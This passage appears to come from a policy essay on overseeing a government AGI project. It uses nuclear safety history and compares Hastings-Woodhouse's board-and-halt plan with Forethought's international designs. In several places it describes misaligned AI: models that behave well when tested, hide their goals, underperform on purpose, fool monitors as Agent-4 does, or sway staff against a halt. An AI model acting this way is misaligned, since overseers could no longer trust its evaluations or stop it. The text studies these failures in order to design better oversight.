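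Who could stop the work seems to explain the results best. In most of the failures, the people who judged the danger also had to meet the schedule, or worked for someone who did. The Navy let inspectors from outside a ship's command keep the ship in port. The NRC failed to prevent the meltdown at Three Mile Island, but its power over licences had forced the owner to pay for a containment building. A separate body with the power to stop work may therefore matter more than who owns the project or how secret it is.

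Eight cases can't establish this. They are famous mostly because something went wrong, and a secret programme that dealt with a danger successfully may have left no public record. With so few and such varied cases, it is easy to find some feature that seems to separate the programmes that handled danger well from those that handled it badly. The Soviet accidents also happened in a country where courts, newspapers and elections could not restrain the government, so they are a poor guide to an American project.

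Independent oversight may also be partly a result of low pressure. Congress gave the weapons plants a safety board when the arms race was ending, and even then refused to let it stop production. If governments accept strong regulators only when work is not urgent, projects with strong regulators will tend to be safer even if the regulators have no effect. The AEC's two sets of rules provide better evidence, because they applied to plants in the same country, under the same agency, in the same years. But the secret plants were also the ones doing the urgent work.

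### How far AI resembles nuclear technology

Most of these cases are nuclear, and several writers think nuclear history is a bad guide to AI. Gibbons notes that this comparison has become far more popular than dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials. She points out that a nuclear weapon kills directly, perhaps half an hour after one person gives the order. Companies release AI models to the public, unlike nuclear weapons, and the harm she fears comes later, when ill-intentioned people misuse a released model.

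Her criticism applies more to comparisons with nuclear weapons than to comparisons with the plants that made them. A misaligned model that a project uses only for its own research has more in common with a badly run reactor at Savannah River than with a warhead. With both the model and the reactor, the danger comes from the organisation's own work, and the staff are the first people who could notice it.

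Like Cheng and Katzke, Poneman (2024) stresses in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that AI, unlike the bomb, is mainly the work of private companies. A government that took over AI companies would inherit their habits and some of their outside critics, so it might take years to become as closed as the AEC. The historian Tooze (2026) worries in *Against historic normalization* that historical comparisons are falsely comforting, because everyone knows that the nuclear arms race ended without a nuclear war. The history of the weapons plants is less comforting, because cleaning them up will cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

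*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 academic works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It finds that critics often object to proposals based on the analogy because the technologies differ, but argues that the comparison can still inform policy. Researchers use it in four areas, including domestic safety regulation. The lesson about separating the people who judge safety from those who manage production belongs in that area, and it depends more on how people behave under pressure than on physics.

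Physics matters more for finding the danger, which is the first step of safety diligence. Anyone with the right instrument can measure radioactive material in a river, and mercury behaves the same whether or not an inspector is present. Bethe could dismiss the fear of a burning atmosphere because physicists already understood the relevant reactions fairly well. Researchers have no comparable theory of what a trained model will do, and a misaligned model might behave well whenever it recognised a test. Inspectors with full access to an AGI project and the power to stop work might therefore still find nothing wrong with a dangerous model.

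## Rules that would make a state project check its systems

Nuclear history suggests that a state project needs someone who can stop work and doesn't have to meet the schedule. Hastings-Woodhouse has the most detailed plan for arranging this in an AGI project. She drew on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and assumed that the US government had already brought all AGI development under its direct control. She takes no position on whether it should. Her plan has seven features:

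1. reporting rules and protected channels that carry bad news to the leadership
2. emergency protocols for pausing work
3. a board of technical experts with the legal power to refuse
4. an audit team, and a separate team that only estimates risk
5. a division that tracks foreign projects and plans for crises
6. a project to develop ways of verifying treaties
7. limits on how the project uses AI to do its own research.

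### From a report to a halt

Technical teams would report every few months, whenever a model showed a listed capability, and after every set increase in effective computing power, which counts better methods as well as more chips. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in 2025 that OpenAI's policy was to retest its models each time effective computing power doubled, while Anthropic waited for a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind for a sixfold one. If effective computing power grew tenfold in a year, OpenAI's rule would require three rounds of tests and each of the others only one.

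Reporting on a fixed schedule becomes much less useful once AI does most of the research. If research ran 30 times faster than before, a project that reported every quarter would make seven and a half years' progress between reports.

Staff would have to report a listed capability well before it reached the level at which work must stop, so that leaders had time to prepare. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, which the US government has used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. That speed would help if a model were breaking out of its test environment. It would do little in the case of the hypothetical model that makes odd errors in monitoring tools, because nobody would have thought to list that behavior.

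Any technician who feared an imminent disaster could halt a training run by telling one designated contact, who would carry out the order. Senior staff would take turns as the contact and stay away from the model during their turn, so that it could not talk them out of a halt. Within an hour, the technician would have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, they would refer it to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume training.

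A spy could abuse this power to slow the project down. But a false alarm would delay a training run that may last months by about an hour, because a longer pause needs approval from more senior people. Toyota accepts similar delays in its factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it.

The researcher who found the odd errors has no reason to expect a disaster within hours, so she would probably use the project's dissent channel rather than ask for a halt. She might ask for a halt if the project were about to train its next model with the suspect tools.

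### Safety cases and the board

A model would have to pass a checkpoint before its main training run, before the further training that shapes its behaviour, before anyone in the project used it for research, and each time it gained access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint the technical team would present a safety case to the board. If the team couldn't make a convincing one, the model would go no further.

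This reverses the burden of proof that the Challenger engineers faced, when managers in effect asked them to show that a launch was unsafe. American nuclear regulators already require a reactor's designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the board to set similar limits for AI, perhaps stricter ones for losing control of a model than for other dangers.

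A separate team, with no say in what to do about the risk, would also estimate it for the board. At every checkpoint, this team would put a probability on each way that going ahead could end in catastrophe. Deciding how much risk to accept is a value judgement, and people who have to make it may be tempted to skew the estimates. A 1983 National Research Council report, mostly about hazardous chemicals, recommended that agencies distinguish estimating risk from deciding what to do about it, but not that they assign the two tasks to different staff, who might then talk to each other less. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staff anyway because the stakes are so high, and suggests weekly meetings to keep them talking.

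The audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules, and whether its safety methods worked or only appeared to. The project could have its own special inspector general, like the one the US government appointed for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

The president would nominate the board's civilian members and the Senate would confirm them, as with the two nuclear safety bodies on which Hastings-Woodhouse models the board. Congress would give the board authority to approve or refuse training a model at a new level of computing power, or using a new model for particular kinds of research. The board would judge only technical safety, so it could stop the project but not decide whether to negotiate with China afterwards. She admits that safety and political judgments overlap, since fear of China could affect how much risk the members would accept.

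Choosing the members would be harder than for a nuclear board, because people disagree about who counts as an expert on AI risk. In one survey of 111 AI experts, most had never heard of some basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas tended to be more worried. The qualifications set for members would therefore partly decide how the board votes. A law that required a strong record of published research might produce a less worried board than one that required knowledge of catastrophic risk.

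Even a sympathetic board might have to refuse most requests. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that following her rules would delay AGI until researchers made scientific breakthroughs, and that the project should prepare for that delay. The science had still not caught up by September 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

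### Making a long pause possible

A government that set up the project to beat China would struggle to accept an open-ended pause. Three of the seven features are meant to make such a pause easier to accept, or to make the project less likely to lose control before it can pause.

The division that tracks foreign projects would estimate how close China was to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse wants it strictly separate from the people building the models, who could justify going faster by exaggerating China's progress. The division would also write detailed plans for crises such as a threat of war, the theft of the model weights or an attempted coup by people inside the project. If the project paused because of a danger the board found credible, the plan would be to tell China, show it the evidence and start negotiating a treaty.

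A treaty would need some way of detecting violations. Inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but they would find no physical trace in a data centre that distinguishes forbidden calculations from permitted ones. One answer is to build the limits into the chips, so that they would not run forbidden work. Supporters of one such design think they could produce convincing prototypes in about 18 months of concentrated effort, while RAND thought this kind of technology might take several years. Even 18 months is a long time to wait during a pause, so the work would have to start at the same time as the project.

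Hastings-Woodhouse would give this work to a national laboratory such as Sandia, outside the project's strictest security, because verification methods are much less sensitive than the models. Other countries could then take part. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor a nuclear treaty in 1988, while they were still rivals.

The seventh feature limits how much authority the project gives to AI systems that do research and how far they may speed up its work. If they made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend at least 30 times as many hours on review to keep up. The project would probably not have enough staff for that, so she proposes a hard limit on the speed-up.

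### One set of stopping thresholds

Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a single project would have an important advantage over competing companies because it could set one level of danger at which work must stop, and no rival company could gain an edge by choosing a higher one.

The companies' own policies support her. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. OpenAI said in 2025 that it "may adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to Fortune. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. One of its executives said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors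 are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

But a single American project would still have a competitor in China, and a president could apply the executive's argument to Beijing. Companies also sometimes pause without a common threshold, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

A law could impose the same threshold on several companies. More than 1,200 staff of the leading laboratories signed the July 2026 statement asking for tools to slow development. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the laboratories want rules that bind every company at once. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal to extend this to China through a verified slowdown, in which several companies in several countries would all develop AI slowly. A single project would be simpler to supervise than several companies, but if it set its threshold too high,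 no other American developer would be working to a stricter one.

Someone would also have to keep the thresholds up to date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI considered its original safety framework, mostly written in late 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. A state project's thresholds would probably go out of date just as fast, but anyone with the power to update them could also relax them.

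### How the voting rule changes a 6–4 decision

In one ending of *AI 2027*, the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using a model that its own researchers suspect of sabotage. A two-thirds rule would have required seven votes, so the motion would have failed. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to require a supermajority whenever the board lets a model past a checkpoint or lets training resume after a pause, but she doesn't specify the fraction.

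The supermajority rule has to apply to votes to continue. If the project instead needed a two-thirds vote to change its plans, the committee's 6–4 vote to slow down in the other ending would have failed too.

A two-thirds rule matters most when the board is divided. For example, if each of the ten members independently has a 60 per cent chance of voting to continue, the motion passes 63 per cent of the time under a simple majority and 38 per cent under the two-thirds rule. If each member has an 80 per cent chance, the figures are 97 and 88 per cent, so the stricter rule rarely changes the result. The rule would catch a larger number of dangerous models, but it would also hold up some safe ones.

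Hastings-Woodhouse would let a simple majority change the reporting requirements, because the board could easily reverse such a decision. But six members who could not win a vote to continue could instead vote to raise the threshold at which staff must report a capability. Fewer warning signs would then reach the board.

### Loyal members, clean evidence and a defiant president

A president could weaken the two-thirds rule by appointing loyal members. If three of the ten always voted to continue, and each of the other seven had a 60 per cent chance of doing so, the motion would pass 71 per cent of the time. It would pass less often under a simple majority rule with ten independent members.

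In June 2026, nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse published her plan, the Supreme Court also gave presidents more power over such boards. It ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that a president can dismiss members of a multimember agency without giving a reason. Nothing now stops a president from removing members who belong to the other party and leaving their seats empty, according to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, named the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the models for the proposed board, among the agencies likely to lose their independence (Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026), *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*).

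Lawyers still disagree about how far the ruling reaches, but Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that officials who exercise the president's power must answer to the president. A board that can halt a government project exercises that power more clearly than one that only gives advice, so the binding power that makes the board useful may also make its members easier to dismiss.

The wording of the voting rule could limit the damage. If the law required two-thirds of the members in office, the president could reverse a 6–4 defeat by dismissing one opponent, because six of the remaining nine is two-thirds. If it required seven votes regardless of how many seats were filled, dismissing an opponent would not help him until the Senate confirmed a replacement. Empty seats would then delay the project, whereas at the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board they have mostly weakened oversight.

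No voting rule helps if the evidence is false, because a model that hid its aims well enough could win approval by ten votes to none. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 knows how to look good to the older model that monitors it. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that models may hide their goals or do badly in tests on purpose, and warns that a hasty fix can teach a model to deceive. Her audit team is a partial answer, because it would test the project's oversight as well as its models. It might give the safety team a model with a hidden fault and see whether they found it. But she also suggests that the risk team could use the project's own models to forecast dangers if the board approved, which might let a misaligned model help estimate its own risk.

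The president could also ignore the board. Hastings-Woodhouse would let him halt training on his own but leave the decision to restart to the board. If he restarted training anyway, the board could not physically stop him, and somebody would have to go to court. The steel seizure case took eight weeks, which could easily be too long if AI were doing research at Agent-4's pace. In a secret project, few people might know there was anything to sue over.

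### Whether a project would keep its own rules

Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a single project would keep rules like these. In Forethought's note on merging, they point out that a company with competitors has to sell good products and face its rivals' scrutiny, whether or not its managers want to. The checks on a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so its leaders could drop them more easily. They ask what would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and say they have seen no plan that comes close to an answer.

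They were thinking mainly of checks on the project's power, such as limits on its political lobbying. The objection is weaker for safety checks, because competition also puts a company that stops at a disadvantage, as Anthropic's abandoned pledge shows. A company can also change its policy at any time, while a project would need Congress to repeal a law, or would have to break it.

So the objection applies most strongly to Hastings-Woodhouse's plan late in the project, when the models are most powerful and the board most needs to be able to refuse. Forethought made one suggestion that could help, though it was meant for a leading project that still had competitors. The leader would have to sell those competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Outsiders would then stay close enough behind to understand what the leader was doing.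 A secret state project would probably resist this, because each buyer would give China another place to steal a model from.

Hadshar and Davidson also note that good rules for one project and good rules for several are probably correlated, since both depend on a competent government. A government that could write and enforce Hastings-Woodhouse's rules might therefore be able to regulate private companies well too, and would then have less need for a single project.

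### A project run by several democracies

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that, if AGI led very quickly to superintelligence, the first project to build it could become so powerful that it was in effect a world government. In that case, a project run by a group of democracies would be safer than one run by a single country, because the other members could resist if one became authoritarian. Forethought also wants the arrangement to be temporary, since people could design a better one later with AI's help. It argues only that the possibility of a de facto world government makes a joint project more desirable, and leaves many other considerations aside.

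Forethought's companion note, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives a detailed version, though Forethought expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be proportional to shares, and the United States would hold 52 per cent, so it could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

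The founders' agreement is the more important condition, but the draft treaty in the same note leaves it out. The other eight founders would together hold only 15 per cent of the votes. If nobody else had votes at first, the United States would have 52 out of 67, or about 78 per cent, and could make even the major decisions alone. The treaty would also have to specify whether using a model inside the project counts as deploying it; in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain denies that it does.

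The project would also have checks that don't depend on anyone obeying a vote. Half of its computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically possible, the project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. Forethought proposes these measures to prevent an American takeover, but they could also enforce a safety pause against a president who ignored the board.

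Forethought expects an international project to be more bureaucratic than an American one, and possibly harder to secure. It also wants training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to put the project far ahead of its competitors. This would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought would accept in exchange for the ability to stop and start development, because even a pause of a few months could be very valuable.

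### A project that only does pre-training

In the other design, which Forethought suggests, a single project could do only pre-training and safety testing. Pre-training is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data, before further training turns it into a useful product. The project would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them.

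No American company could then gain an edge by rushing the pre-training of a bigger model, but the companies could still race to adapt the models they received. Misalignment can also begin during adaptation, so the companies would need their own checks. The project would have to do some further training itself, because it could learn little about how the finished product would behave from a model that had only been pre-trained. If the project used its models for its own research, the most dangerous work could still happen where no customer would see it.

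| Step | Hastings-Woodhouse's US project | Project of several democracies | Pre-training project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a warning sign | Regular tests and an audit team, but few outsiders | Experts from several countries could look | Companies and customers examine the shared models, but not the newest one |
| Reporting it | Emergency and dissent channels; any technician can halt training | Staff might be able to turn to more than one government | Company staff could speak about shared models more freely than the project's staff |
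| Judging it | A technical board, with separate estimates of risk | Governments that distrust each other, but may lack expertise | The project judges its own models, with no products of its own to sell |
| Acting on it | No approval, no progress, unless the president defies the board | Kill switches and divided keys | The project can withhold its next model from every company, but they may keep using the current one |

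Neither of Forethought's proposals includes a technical board like the one Hastings-Woodhouse describes, but either could add one. A board would be most useful in the project run by several democracies, where the other founders could back the board's refusal by withholding their parts of the key. It would still need competent members and depend on evidence that a misaligned model might have shaped.
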